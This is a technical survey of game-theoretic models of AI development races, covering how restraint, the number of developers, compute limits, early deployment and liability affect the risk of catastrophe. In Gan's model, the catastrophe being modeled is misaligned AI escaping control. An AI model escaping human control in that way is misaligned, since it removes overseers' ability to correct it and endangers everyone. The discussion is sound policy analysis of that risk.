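Restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe, F, which benefits everyone, but it also lowers the chance of winning, p, which hurts only the developer showing restraint. Suppose two equal developers, A and B, have π = 0.5 and run no risk, so each expects 0.25. A then removes some restrictions from its system, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent and the probability of catastrophe from zero to 2 percent. A now expects 0.274 and B expects 0.176. If B can restore its even chance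 without adding to the risk, it will, and both then expect 0.225, which is less than they started with.

### Why everyone ends up equally reckless

In Polborn's 2025 model, developers choose how loosely to restrain their systems, and the loosest choice sets the risk for everyone. Looseness beyond some critical level triggers a catastrophe, but nobody knows that level in advance. If no developer crosses it, they compete for the prize in a Tullock contest, with looseness in place of effort.

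In Polborn's numerical example, risk rises in proportion to looseness, so one can describe each developer's choice by the risk it carries. Suppose r, the decisiveness of the contest, is 4. Developer A chooses a level that carries a 30 percent risk, and developer B chooses one that carries 20 percent. Both face the higher risk of 30 percent, and B has only a 16 percent chance of winning. If B loosens to A's level, its chance rises to 50 percent and the risk stays the same. Any developer stricter than the loosest can gain this way, so all developers choose the same level in every equilibrium without randomising.

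Both developers taking the maximum risk is always an equilibrium, for the same reason. Suppose the loosest possible system carries a 90 percent risk and both have chosen it. If B cuts its system's risk to 80 percent, its chance of winning falls to 38 percent, but the overall risk stays at 90 percent because of A, so B has no reason to do it.

### How much restraint can survive

A safer level can be an equilibrium only if no developer gains by loosening slightly. In a Tullock contest between n equal developers, loosening by 1 percent raises a developer's chance of winning by about r(n − 1)/n² percentage points. If there is no catastrophe, this gain is worth π times as much.

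The loss depends on the survival elasticity, ε, which is the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the loosest developer loosens by another 1 percent. In the proportional example, if the risk is 20 percent, loosening by 1 percent raises it to 20.2 percent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 80 to 79.8 percent, a relative fall of 0.25 percent, so ε is 0.25. At a risk of 50 percent, ε is 1. In a catastrophe, each developer loses 1 plus the π/n it could otherwise expect from the contest.

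So nobody gains by loosening slightly if

r(n − 1)π/n² ≤ ε(1 + π/n)

Dividing both sides by 1 + π/n gives Polborn's condition, in which he writes α for r:

r(n − 1)π / (n(n + π)) ≤ ε

The left side measures the competitive pressure to loosen. With two developers, r = 4 and π = 0.5, it is 0.40. The elasticity reaches 0.40 at a risk of 29 percent, so the developers can't sustain a lower risk. At that level, each developer's expected payoff is −0.11, which is worse than the payoff of 0 from losing for certain in a world without the risk.

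When developers value the prize differently, the lowest risk they can sustain depends only on the highest π. Suppose A has π = 0.1 and B has π = 0.5. Two developers like A could hold the risk to 9 percent, but B would loosen its precautions from that level, and A would then match B. The lowest risk A and B can sustain is 29 percent, the same as for two developers like B, and it would stay there even if A were more careful.

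Polborn illustrates a very low π with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of ending mankind, which Polborn interprets as π = 0. Compton later settled on a maximum acceptable risk of about three in a million. In Polborn's model, that limit would have protected nobody if a rival project had been willing to accept more.

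### When a slight advantage decides the race

The pressure to loosen is proportional to r, so a high enough r can overcome any fear of catastrophe. Suppose r is 40, two developers have π = 0.1, and both have chosen a level with a 10 percent risk. If one loosens by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 percent, while the risk rises to 10.1 percent. It gains about 0.009 from the better chance and loses about 0.001 from the added risk. Its rival then matches it, which restores the even chance but leaves the added risk. One or the other will have a reason to keep loosening until the risk reaches 49 percent.

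Polborn proves that for any positive prize, there is some r above which maximal recklessness is the only equilibrium. But if the prize is small, r has to be very large. In the proportional example with two developers, the risk reaches 50 percent only if r is at least 2 + 4/π, which is 42 when π is 0.1 and 402 when π is 0.01. When r is 402, a developer that is 1 percent looser has a 98 percent chance of winning. So a trivial prize can lead to extreme danger only if a tiny advantage makes winning almost certain. Polborn adds that the result can fail if loosening is expensive, for example because it requires investing more in the technology.

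*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that trade safety for performance. Here too, the risk rises with decisiveness, the degree to which performance determines the winner, unless each state can see the other's capability. Even then, the risk is higher when the better performer is sure to win than when performance hardly matters.

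They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942, American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb was feasible, and the United States spent heavily on speed and proportionally less on safety. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which alone could explain the change.

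### Which level developers would settle on

Polborn's condition rules out some levels of risk but does not identify a single equilibrium. In the example with r = 4 and π = 0.5, any shared level of risk from 29 percent to the 90 percent maximum is an equilibrium.

Polborn's reason for expecting the safest equilibrium comes from Hirshleifer (1983), *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much of a shared benefit everyone gets. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. Nobody gains by building higher than the others, so there are many equilibria in which everyone builds to the same height, up to the height preferred by whoever values the wall least relative to its cost. Everyone prefers the highest of these, so it is a natural one to expect.

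The argument is stronger when people choose in turn. The first builder knows that the second will match any height up to that maximum, so it has no reason to build lower. Varian shows that the best equilibrium is then the only one, and Polborn says the same of his own model. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that laboratory subjects who chose in turn behaved much as the theory predicts. But large groups whose members choose at the same time often fail to reach the outcome best for all.

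In the AI example, a little suspicion can be enough to undo restraint. Suppose both developers are at 29 percent, but A suspects that B has secretly loosened to 35 percent. If A thinks the chance of this is more than 22 percent, it does better to move to 35 percent too. Once both are there, neither can reduce the risk by tightening alone. Restraint is more likely to fail through gradual loosening than through a large jump, because A would have to be about 97 percent sure that B had gone to the 90 percent maximum before following it there.

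Taking turns can lead to an even safer outcome in this example, because the developer that chooses first can quit. If A withdraws irreversibly and B can see that it has, B can win while taking almost no risk. A then gets close to 0, which is better than the −0.11 it expects at 29 percent. The withdrawal has to be irreversible because A would be tempted to come back once B had settled on a tightly restrained system.

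Varian notes that a legal standard of care can help people settle on the best equilibrium, because everyone then knows what to expect. A published safety standard might do the same for AI developers. In the example, though, a standard stricter than 29 percent would also need enforcement, since each developer would gain by breaking it.

### Whether two competitors are the worst case

A single developer in Polborn's model has nobody to beat, so it would take no risk. Adding a second developer creates the danger, but Polborn claims that adding more reduces it, which would make two the worst possible number. As a test of this claim, the table gives the lowest risk that the developers can sustain in the proportional example with r = 4.

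| Developers | Pressure, π = 0.5 | Lowest risk | Pressure, π = 10 | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 29% | 1.67 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 28% | 2.05 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 23% | 2.13 | 68% |

Adding a third developer affects the pressure to loosen in two opposite ways. Loosening by 1 percent improves a developer's chance of winning by 11 percent less than it does with two developers, which lowers the pressure. But each developer also expects a smaller share of the prize, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe, which raises the pressure. When π is 0.5, the loss from a catastrophe falls by 7 percent, from 1.25 to 1.17, and the pressure falls overall. When π is 10, the loss falls by 28 percent, from 6 to 4.33, and the pressure rises. The two effects balance when π is 1. Adding a fourth developer lowers the pressure if π is below 5.

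Polborn proves his claim only for π up to 1. He considers this a mild restriction because someone with π = 1 would accept a coin toss between winning the prize and a catastrophe, and he expects almost everyone to refuse. That expectation is reasonable if the catastrophe would kill the person deciding, but less so for a company that counts only its own losses, because it can lose no more than its own value. Gan's calibration, for example, assumes a prize worth three times what a losing lab keeps, which corresponds to π = 3. At that value, a third developer would increase the pressure to race.

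The condition also covers only small changes, and a larger one can be profitable when r is high. Suppose there are ten developers, r is 30 and π is 0.1. The condition allows a risk of 21 percent. But if one developer loosened by a tenth, its chance of winning would rise from 10 to 66 percent, while the risk would rise only to 23 percent. The lowest risk at which no developer gains from any change is about 34 percent. With two developers the risk would be 42 percent, so having ten still lowers it, but by much less than the condition implies.

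Other models reach the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. For example, firms share a fixed pool of resources in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and hazards add up across labs in Gan's model.

### Whose choice sets the risk

Polborn's result on the number of developers depends on which developer causes the catastrophe. In his model, the least careful developer endangers itself whether it wins or loses, so adding rivals doesn't make its carelessness any less dangerous to itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes instead that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A team that cuts corners then suffers for it only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more teams.

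When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, Armstrong and colleagues put the probability of disaster at

1 − μ/(en)

or at zero if μ is larger than en. Here e is enmity, which is 1 if a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With e = 1 and μ = 1.5, the risk is 25 percent with two teams, 50 percent with three and 70 percent with five.

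Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster, so safety is a weighted average of both states' choices. Suppose neither state knows its capability, enmity is 1, and each would choose a safety level of 0.6 if only the winner's choice counted. If both choices count equally, each chooses 0.3, and the risk of disaster rises from 40 to 70 percent. Each state chooses less safety because part of the benefit of its caution comes when its rival wins, and a state with an enmity of 1 places no value on a safe world in which it has lost.

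Polborn's rule assumes that one critical level applies to every developer's system. That made sense for the atomic bomb, since the atmosphere would have burned or not regardless of who set off the explosion. AI systems that differ in design may fail for unrelated reasons. If two systems each had an independent 29 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 49 percent. A developer could then reduce the danger by being stricter than its rival, so the argument that everyone must choose the same level would fail.

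## Whether more developers make the race more dangerous

If developers' systems can fail independently, each new developer adds a source of danger. A new developer also changes how hard the others race, and whether this change makes a catastrophe more likely depends on the model.

### Splitting the same resources among more firms

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. In the newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause disaster when it arrives.

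The paper's abstract and the UChicago Harris summary give these results without equations. A simple example reproduces the main ones, though the paper's formulas may differ. Suppose equal firms share a pool of resources that would produce AGI at a rate of 0.6 a year if they spent all of it on speed. A firm's chance of finishing first is proportional to its spending on speed. The chance that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of the winner's budget spent on speed. A safe win is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and firms discount the future at 5 percent a year.

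Let z be the share a firm spends on speed and U the payoff it expects from the race as a whole. Winning is worth 100 − 200z on average, after allowing for the risk, but it ends a race that was worth U. Extra speed also makes the firm's AGI more dangerous, at a cost of 200z. The firm stops adding speed when

100 − 200z − U = 200z

or z = (100 − U)/400. The better a firm's prospects, the less it hurries.

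| Firms | Risk of catastrophe | Average time to AGI | A firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 12.2 years | 73 | 6% |
| 2 | 22% | 7.6 years | 17 | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 6.7 years | 0 | 25% |
| 6 | 28% | 5.9 years | −16 | 29% |

### Why firms race for something they expect to be bad

In this example, AGI has a negative expected value for each firm when there are more than three, but they still race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this begins the critical market size. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's authors, explained in UChicago Harris's summary that firms race "because other firms are racing". A firm that leaves gives up its chance of winning and is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by another firm.

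With six firms, each expects a payoff of −12 from the race after discounting. If one quit and the others carried on as before, the firm that quit would expect −21. All six would prefer that nobody raced, which would give each zero.

The last column of the table shows why extra resources can make AGI either safer or more dangerous. With two firms, each expects AGI to be good for it on average, so it loses by waiting and has a reason to hurry. Ten times the resources would bring AGI sooner anyway, so the firms could put a larger share into safety. With six firms, each expects AGI to be bad for it and benefits from the wait. Extra resources shorten the wait whatever any one firm does, which makes winning more attractive compared with holding back. With exactly three firms, the expected value is zero, so the length of the wait doesn't matter and extra resources leave the risk unchanged.

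In this example the critical number is 2 + π, where π is again the prize divided by the loss from a catastrophe. The critical number is 5 if the prize is worth three times the loss, and 2.1 if the prize is worth a tenth of the loss.

### Limits, mergers and public projects

A limit on computing power would therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market and increase it in a concentrated one, although it would delay AGI in both. To tell which case applies, a government would have to know how the firms weigh the prize against a catastrophe.

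Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the example, going from six firms to two cuts the risk from 28 to 22 percent, and giving those two ten times the resources cuts it further to 20 percent. But AGI would then arrive in about ten months on average, instead of nearly six years. That might leave governments too little time to prepare, which the example does not take into account.

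UChicago Harris reports that a firm can also gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals should respond by slowing down. If one of two firms commits to spending 18 percent of its budget on speed instead of 22 percent, the other cuts its share to 21 percent. The first firm's expected payoff rises only from 12.4 to 12.8, while its rival's rises to 16.1, so each firm would prefer that the other commit.

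A rule that binds every firm does more. If all six firms in the crowded market had to keep their spending on speed to 10 percent, each firm's expected payoff would rise from −12 to about 3. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita notes that firms might therefore call for regulation out of self-interest. There are other selfish reasons to want regulation. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, cite critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

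The paper also examines a cautious public project, which UChicago Harris says would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. In the example, private firms can instead become less careful. If a public project as large as either of two private firms joins the race and spends 10 percent of its budget on speed, the private firms raise the share they spend on speed from 21.9 to 22.9 percent, because they are less likely to win and have less to lose. The overall risk still falls, to about 21 percent, because the public project sometimes finishes first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that cautious public entry can improve welfare in some environments.

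### How much faster labs go than they would together

Gan fixes safety spending at 5 percent of each lab's compute and asks how much competition speeds up capability research. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In the baseline, three competing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If the labs all had to use the same research share, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent probability of catastrophe.

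That rule would set the research share at 0.06 percent. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever labs do, so they could still finish. After 69 months, compute would have grown about 2,900-fold, and 0.06 percent of it would be more than all the compute the labs started with. If a common rule could delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the best such rule would still leave a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

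The two paces differ because the labs weigh a month's delay differently. Gan measures the benefit of a delay by how much it lowers the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of about 11 percent, and one of 1.39 means 75 percent. Each month of delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent, because money that arrives later is worth less. If all three labs wait together, none falls behind, so waiting a month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

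A lab that waits alone also loses ground in the contest, which lowers its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent. Since each lab's system contributes a third of the danger, one lab's delay lowers the total hazard by only a third as much as a delay by all three. So a lab will wait alone only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the hazard by at least 3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25 points. Gan calls this threshold a hurdle, and the hurdle for racing labs is 33 times the hurdle for coordinated ones.

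### Why the contest's share depends on the order

The contest for the prize and the hazard externality both raise the hurdle. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from a lab's speed that falls on other labs, which the lab ignores. Gan removes each of these two causes separately.

| | Lab ignores harm to the others | Lab counts all the hazard from its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Speed helps win the prize | Hurdle 8.25, risk 75% | Hurdle 2.75, risk 33% |
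| Speed doesn't affect the prize | Hurdle 0.75, risk 12% | Hurdle 0.25, risk 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

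The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard needs a reduction three times as large to justify any private loss from waiting, including the loss from falling behind. The contest therefore adds 7.5 points to the required reduction when labs ignore the harm to others and only 2.5 when they count it, so its contribution to the danger has no single value.

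The shares also depend on how dangerous full speed is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap, and removing it second closes 20 percent. The average is 44 percent, so the externality explains more of the gap than the contest does.

Gan assumed that labs spend half their compute on research and chose the strength of the contest to produce that speed, so the calculation isn't evidence that contests drive labs to spend that much. If labs actually race for some other reason, such as believing that only they can be trusted with AGI, the calculation will wrongly attribute their speed to the contest.

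### Two labs, three labs or more

In Gan's model, each lab brings its own compute, so adding a lab doesn't reduce the others' compute. The main calculation also assumes that if all labs choose the same research share, the total hazard doesn't depend on the number of labs. The extra danger described below therefore comes entirely from labs racing harder.

| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
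|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Each extra lab gives the others one more rival to take business from and reduces the share of the total hazard that each lab takes into account. The hurdle rises from 5.0 points with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. With four or more, labs put 5 percent into safety and everything else into capability research.

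If each additional lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the hurdle peaks at three labs. It falls to about 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, so labs may race less hard as more enter. Total risk still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs, because more systems create danger. Gan doesn't claim this must hold for other inputs.

### If labs published everything

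Ideal open source, where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, would remove both forces. No lab could get ahead, because all the labs would advance together. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's technology, so the lab would bear the full danger that its work added. In Gan's calibration, labs would then slow to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it.

This depends on the labs publishing everything without delay. If they publish late or keep some research secret, each gains a head start from its own work, and part of the contest returns. Foreign developers, which the model leaves out, could also use the findings without publishing their own. The catastrophe in the model is misaligned AI escaping control, so the calculation doesn't count the harm that people could do with published systems. The calculation is therefore a poor argument for releasing today's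 AI systems, though it shows why keeping findings secret can make labs hurry.

### If one lab slows down

If one of the three labs slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals, acting in their own interest, cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is substantial, but it is only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

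When one lab slows slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a losing lab keeps, where N is the number of labs. If the prize is less than that, they speed up. With two labs, as in the example of a firm that gains by committing to go slower, the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three labs it is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so the rivals hardly react to a small change. With five labs it is 15. A small act of restraint is therefore more likely to backfire when there are many labs.

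### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the US President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team make sure these controls work. Each also agreed to use an independent auditor or evaluator and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and has no terms on how fast labs develop AI.

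Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Making the accord's audits compulsory would not remove that incentive. Audits might lead labs to do more safety research or make that research more productive, but part of the benefit would be lost. If safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed. Racing labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, which would bring the probability back up to 66 percent.

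An audit could still slow a particular lab if it found a problem that made the lab postpone its next model. Gan doesn't model how well the monitoring works, and the accord sets no penalty for a lab that goes ahead anyway.

### When Gan's calculation breaks down

The figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the actual risk. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does the assumption that a system of independent safety assessments would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan chose the split of compute, the growth rate of compute and the value of the prize.

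For some other inputs, such as a race that takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest would lead labs to spend exactly half their compute on research. Delay gives labs time to learn about safety, but it also exposes them to dangerous systems for longer. In an 18-month race, an extra month avoids 10.8 points of hazard through learning and adds 2.6 through exposure. In a nine-month race with the same total risk, the extra month avoids 11.0 points but adds 6.4, because the danger is more concentrated. A lab whose rivals spend half their compute on research would then do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as it could. If Gan keeps the baseline contest but drops the 50 percent requirement, labs in the nine-month race put 95 percent of their compute into research, so the contest still rewards speed, but the assumed 50 percent was wrong for that case.

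The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because impatience and the hazard externality would then be enough to push labs past 50 percent without the contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't conditional on labs racing at full speed, so the probability the model needs should be higher, but many researchers may still think it is close to 11.8 percent.

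### Why the models disagree about numbers

Polborn found in 2025 that a third developer can make a race safer, but in the 2026 model he co-wrote, splitting the industry makes the race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because the models make different assumptions.

| Model | What a new developer does to resources | Whose choices set the risk | Value of the prize | Effect of adding developers beyond two |
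|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No budget to divide | The winner's | Depends on how bad a rival's safe win would be | Can increase risk |
| Polborn | No budget to divide | The loosest developer's | No more than the loss from a catastrophe | Lowers the least risk that developers can sustain |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Splits a fixed pool | Apparently the winner's | Very large | Increases risk |
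| Gan | Adds its own compute | Every lab's, added up | Three times what a losing lab keeps | Increases risk in the calibrated cases |

Suppose two developers each build a system with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and then a third developer does the same. If the risk depends only on the winner's system, it stays at 10 percent. It also stays at 10 percent if it depends only on the least safe system, since the third system is as safe as the others. If each system can independently cause a catastrophe, the risk rises from 19 to 27 percent, even before any developer changes its behaviour.

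Developers' responses to additional rivals can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. If the risk depends only on the winner's system, having more rivals gives a developer less reason to be careful. If it depends on the least careful developer's system, adding a third developer reduces the pressure to relax precautions, provided that the prize is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger instead depends on the most advanced technology, so a new firm that stays behind doesn't directly add to it. If firms can see immediately when another stops, they will go only so far, and the argument for this limit extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops at the limit can expect the rest to notice and stop too. The argument also requires every firm to be sure that the others are rational, which is less plausible with ten firms than with two.

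In the earlier example, whether new developers bring extra resources affects the timing of AGI more than the risk. If six firms share the resources that two had, the risk rises from 22 to 28 percent and AGI takes 5.9 years on average. If each new firm instead brings as much as each of the first two had, the risk rises to 29 percent and AGI takes 1.9 years on average.

Each assumption about resources is plausible over a different period. For a year or two, factories can make only so many advanced chips, so a new lab probably takes some that its rivals would have used. Over a longer period, its investors can pay for more factories. When two labs merge, they keep their chips and staff, but closing a lab removes its resources from the race only if its rivals can't buy its chips or hire its researchers.

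All four models imply that a single developer would be safer than two. Their results differ on whether going from five developers to two would help, which is a more realistic choice for a competition authority. None of the models includes the danger of leaving one company or government in sole control of AGI. A country that reduced its own industry to one developer could also still face a rival abroad.

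## Deploying early to avoid coming second

Developers choose both how to build a system and when to deploy it. In a preemption game, players choose only when to act, and each wants to act just before its rival. Economists use these games to study when firms launch products or adopt new technology, and a recent model applies them to AGI.

### How each rival moves a little earlier

Suppose two developers are working on similar products, which improve every month until month 12. Whoever launches first, in month t, earns 10t − 30, and whoever launches second earns 10. If both plan to launch in month 12 and a coin toss decides who is first, each expects (90 + 10)/2 = 50. But either could launch in month 11 and earn 80. Its rival would then rather launch in month 10 and earn 70, and so on. The launch date stops moving earlier at month 4, when launching first or second earns 10.

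*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that the threat of preemption equalises two competing firms' payoffs, which economists call rent equalisation. In the example, each developer ends up with 10, although they could have earned 100 between them by waiting. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) describes this loss as rent dissipation, which here comes from launching too early rather than from spending.

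Fudenberg and Tirole found that payoffs need not be equal with more than two firms, and that two firms may both wait for the best joint date if moving first gains them little. If the second developer in the example could launch immediately after the first and take half the market, neither would gain by launching before month 12.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting is especially valuable when the future is uncertain. Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 110 today, but in a year it will be worth either 160 or 60, with equal probability. Investing now earns 10. Waiting a year and investing only if the value has risen earns 60 half the time, or 30 on average. But if a rival has more than a two-thirds chance of taking the project during that year, investing now is better.

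*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms that can each pay once to start research toward the same patent. The patent's value fluctuates. Discoveries come at random, so the firm that starts second can still win. Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent, the patent's value has no trend and a volatility of 20 percent a year, and each active firm makes discoveries at a rate of 0.2 a year. By Weeds's formulas, a firm with no rival would wait until its research was worth 1.86 times its cost. With two firms, the first would start at 1.01 times and the second at 1.33 times.

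Rivalry can also make firms delay. When one firm starts research, the other can no longer wait as safely, so it starts sooner. If the advantage of being first is too small to make up for hastening the rival's start, both firms may wait even longer than a firm with no rival would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints for the finish.

### How the cost of ruin cancels out

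In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two states that can each deploy AGI. In his first draft, *The Suicide Region* (December 2025), he asked why the United States and China were accelerating when uncertainty and the chance of catastrophe should have made them wait. He argues that they accelerate because a catastrophe would hurt both states, whichever one caused it.

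Let q be the chance that AGI is safe when a state deploys it, which rises with the time spent on safety research. V is the prize, D is what each state would lose in a catastrophe, and K is the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, a state's expected payoffs are

deploying first: qV − (1 − q)D − K

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − q)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same whether a state or its rival deploys first. The state therefore does better by deploying first whenever qV is greater than K, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

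Suppose q is 0.6, V is 10, D is 100 and deployment costs nothing. Deploying yields 6 − 40 = −34, and letting the rival deploy at the same moment yields −40, so the state deploys even though it expects a large loss. If D were 1,000, the payoffs would be −394 and −400, and deploying would still be better by 6.

### Why the harmful range widens

Now suppose deployment costs 3. A state would rather deploy than let its rival do so once the prize reaches K/q, which is 5. But it can expect a positive payoff from deploying only once the prize reaches

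(K + (1 − q)D)/q

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". The table also gives the threshold for a social planner, who counts both states' losses and so replaces D with 2D.

| Cost of ruin to each state | Prize at which states deploy | Prize at which the deploying state gains | Prize at which the two states gain together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 11.7 | 18.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 71.7 | 138.3 |
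| 1,000 | 5 | 671.7 | 1,338.3 |

A costlier catastrophe widens the region by raising its upper limit. It doesn't make the states any more eager to deploy, but it makes more of the deployments they would choose anyway harmful to them. (The paper subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order when it calculates the width, but the conclusion is right.)

Even the planner's threshold is too low. It leaves out everyone outside the two states, and it compares deploying now only with never deploying, not with waiting. If D is 100 and the prize is 140, the two states would gain a total of 1 by deploying now, but 35 by waiting until q reached 0.7, before subtracting any loss from the delay.

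### Whether a smaller disaster would slow the race

Tan argues that a limited AI disaster, or warning shot, wouldn't by itself persuade states to slow down, though some people expect it to. If a state learns only that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, D rises but still cancels out.

A warning shot could even speed up the race if each state thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a state puts its own chance of success at 60 percent and its rival's at 50 percent. With D at 100 and free deployment, letting the rival deploy now yields −50. Deploying first is better by 16, compared with 6 if the state put both chances at 60 percent. If D were 1,000, deploying first would be better by 106. Tan calls the extra gain from believing one's own AGI is safer the saviour premium, and notes that the leaders of several AI companies have justified racing on similar grounds.

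But a disaster would probably also lower states' estimates of q, and that effect doesn't cancel out. If deployment costs 3 and q falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the prize needed to trigger deployment rises from 5 to 15, so states competing for a prize of 10 would stop. This effect would be weak if the cost of deployment were very low. Tan accepts that a disaster could also help by leading governments to change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to do that.

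### Liability and prize-sharing

One remedy is to impose an extra penalty, P, on whichever state deploys an unsafe AGI. Only that state would bear the penalty, so it doesn't cancel out. The prize needed to trigger deployment rises to (K + (1 − q)P)/q, which equals the planner's threshold when P is 2D. In the example with D at 100 and K at 3, the prize needed rises from 5 to 38.3 with a penalty of 50, and to 138.3 with a penalty of 200.

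As with Naudé and Dimitri's tax on unfriendly AGI, nobody could collect the penalty after a global catastrophe. Tan therefore wants developers to put up collateral in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. His formula doesn't quite match this proposal, because it applies the penalty only when the AGI is unsafe. The certain loss of 80 in collateral would deter a developer as much as a 40 percent chance of losing 200.

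Tan accepts that no company or state could put up enough collateral to cover global ruin, and thinks the measure would work best against disasters that people would survive. Smaller amounts would still discourage deployment. But the players in his model are states, which no regulator can compel.

Prize-sharing instead guarantees the second state a share, S, of the prize. To raise the deployment threshold to the planner's level, S must be

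(1 − q)D / (K + 2(1 − q)D)

In the example, this share is 48 percent. A share of 40 percent would raise the threshold only to 25, because even a small advantage from being first would be worth more than the deployment cost of 3. With an equal split, no prize would be large enough to make a state deploy just to get ahead. Tan recommends combining the two measures, since collateral leaves the winner's prize intact. But a dominant winner could refuse to pay, as with the tax.

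### If the rival would wait

Tan's result assumes that the rival would otherwise deploy at the same moment. Suppose instead that the rival would wait until q had risen from 0.6 to 0.7. With the original figures (a prize of 10, a loss of 100 from ruin and free deployment), standing back now yields −30, compared with −34 from deploying. The size of the loss from ruin matters again because the two choices carry different risks of ruin.

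In Tan's model, q is 1 − e^(−λt) after t years of safety research, where λ measures how fast the research makes AGI safer. If λ is 0.3, q reaches 0.6 after about three years and 0.7 about a year later. Letting the rival go first is then better than deploying now if the rival would wait at least six and a half months. If the loss from ruin were 1,000, a wait of 18 days would be enough. A larger loss therefore makes letting the rival go first more attractive.

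The rivals could still end up racing. A state that expects its rival to deploy when q is 0.7 could deploy at 0.69, the rival could foresee this and deploy earlier still, and so on. If they can move earlier in very small steps, the risk of catastrophe will not deter them. But if a state can get ahead only by deploying when q is 0.1 lower, doing so adds 10 to its expected loss from ruin, which is more than its expected winnings of 10q. If the loss from ruin were only 10, getting ahead would add just 1 to the expected loss and would be worthwhile.

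The rival might also never deploy. If neither state deploys, both get zero, so a state should deploy now only if it is fairly sure that its rival is about to. Suppose the rival will deploy either now or never, and the state can always deploy first. Deploying yields −34, while waiting yields −40 times the chance that the rival deploys, so waiting is better unless that chance is above 85 percent. If the loss from ruin were 1,000, the threshold would be 98.5 percent.

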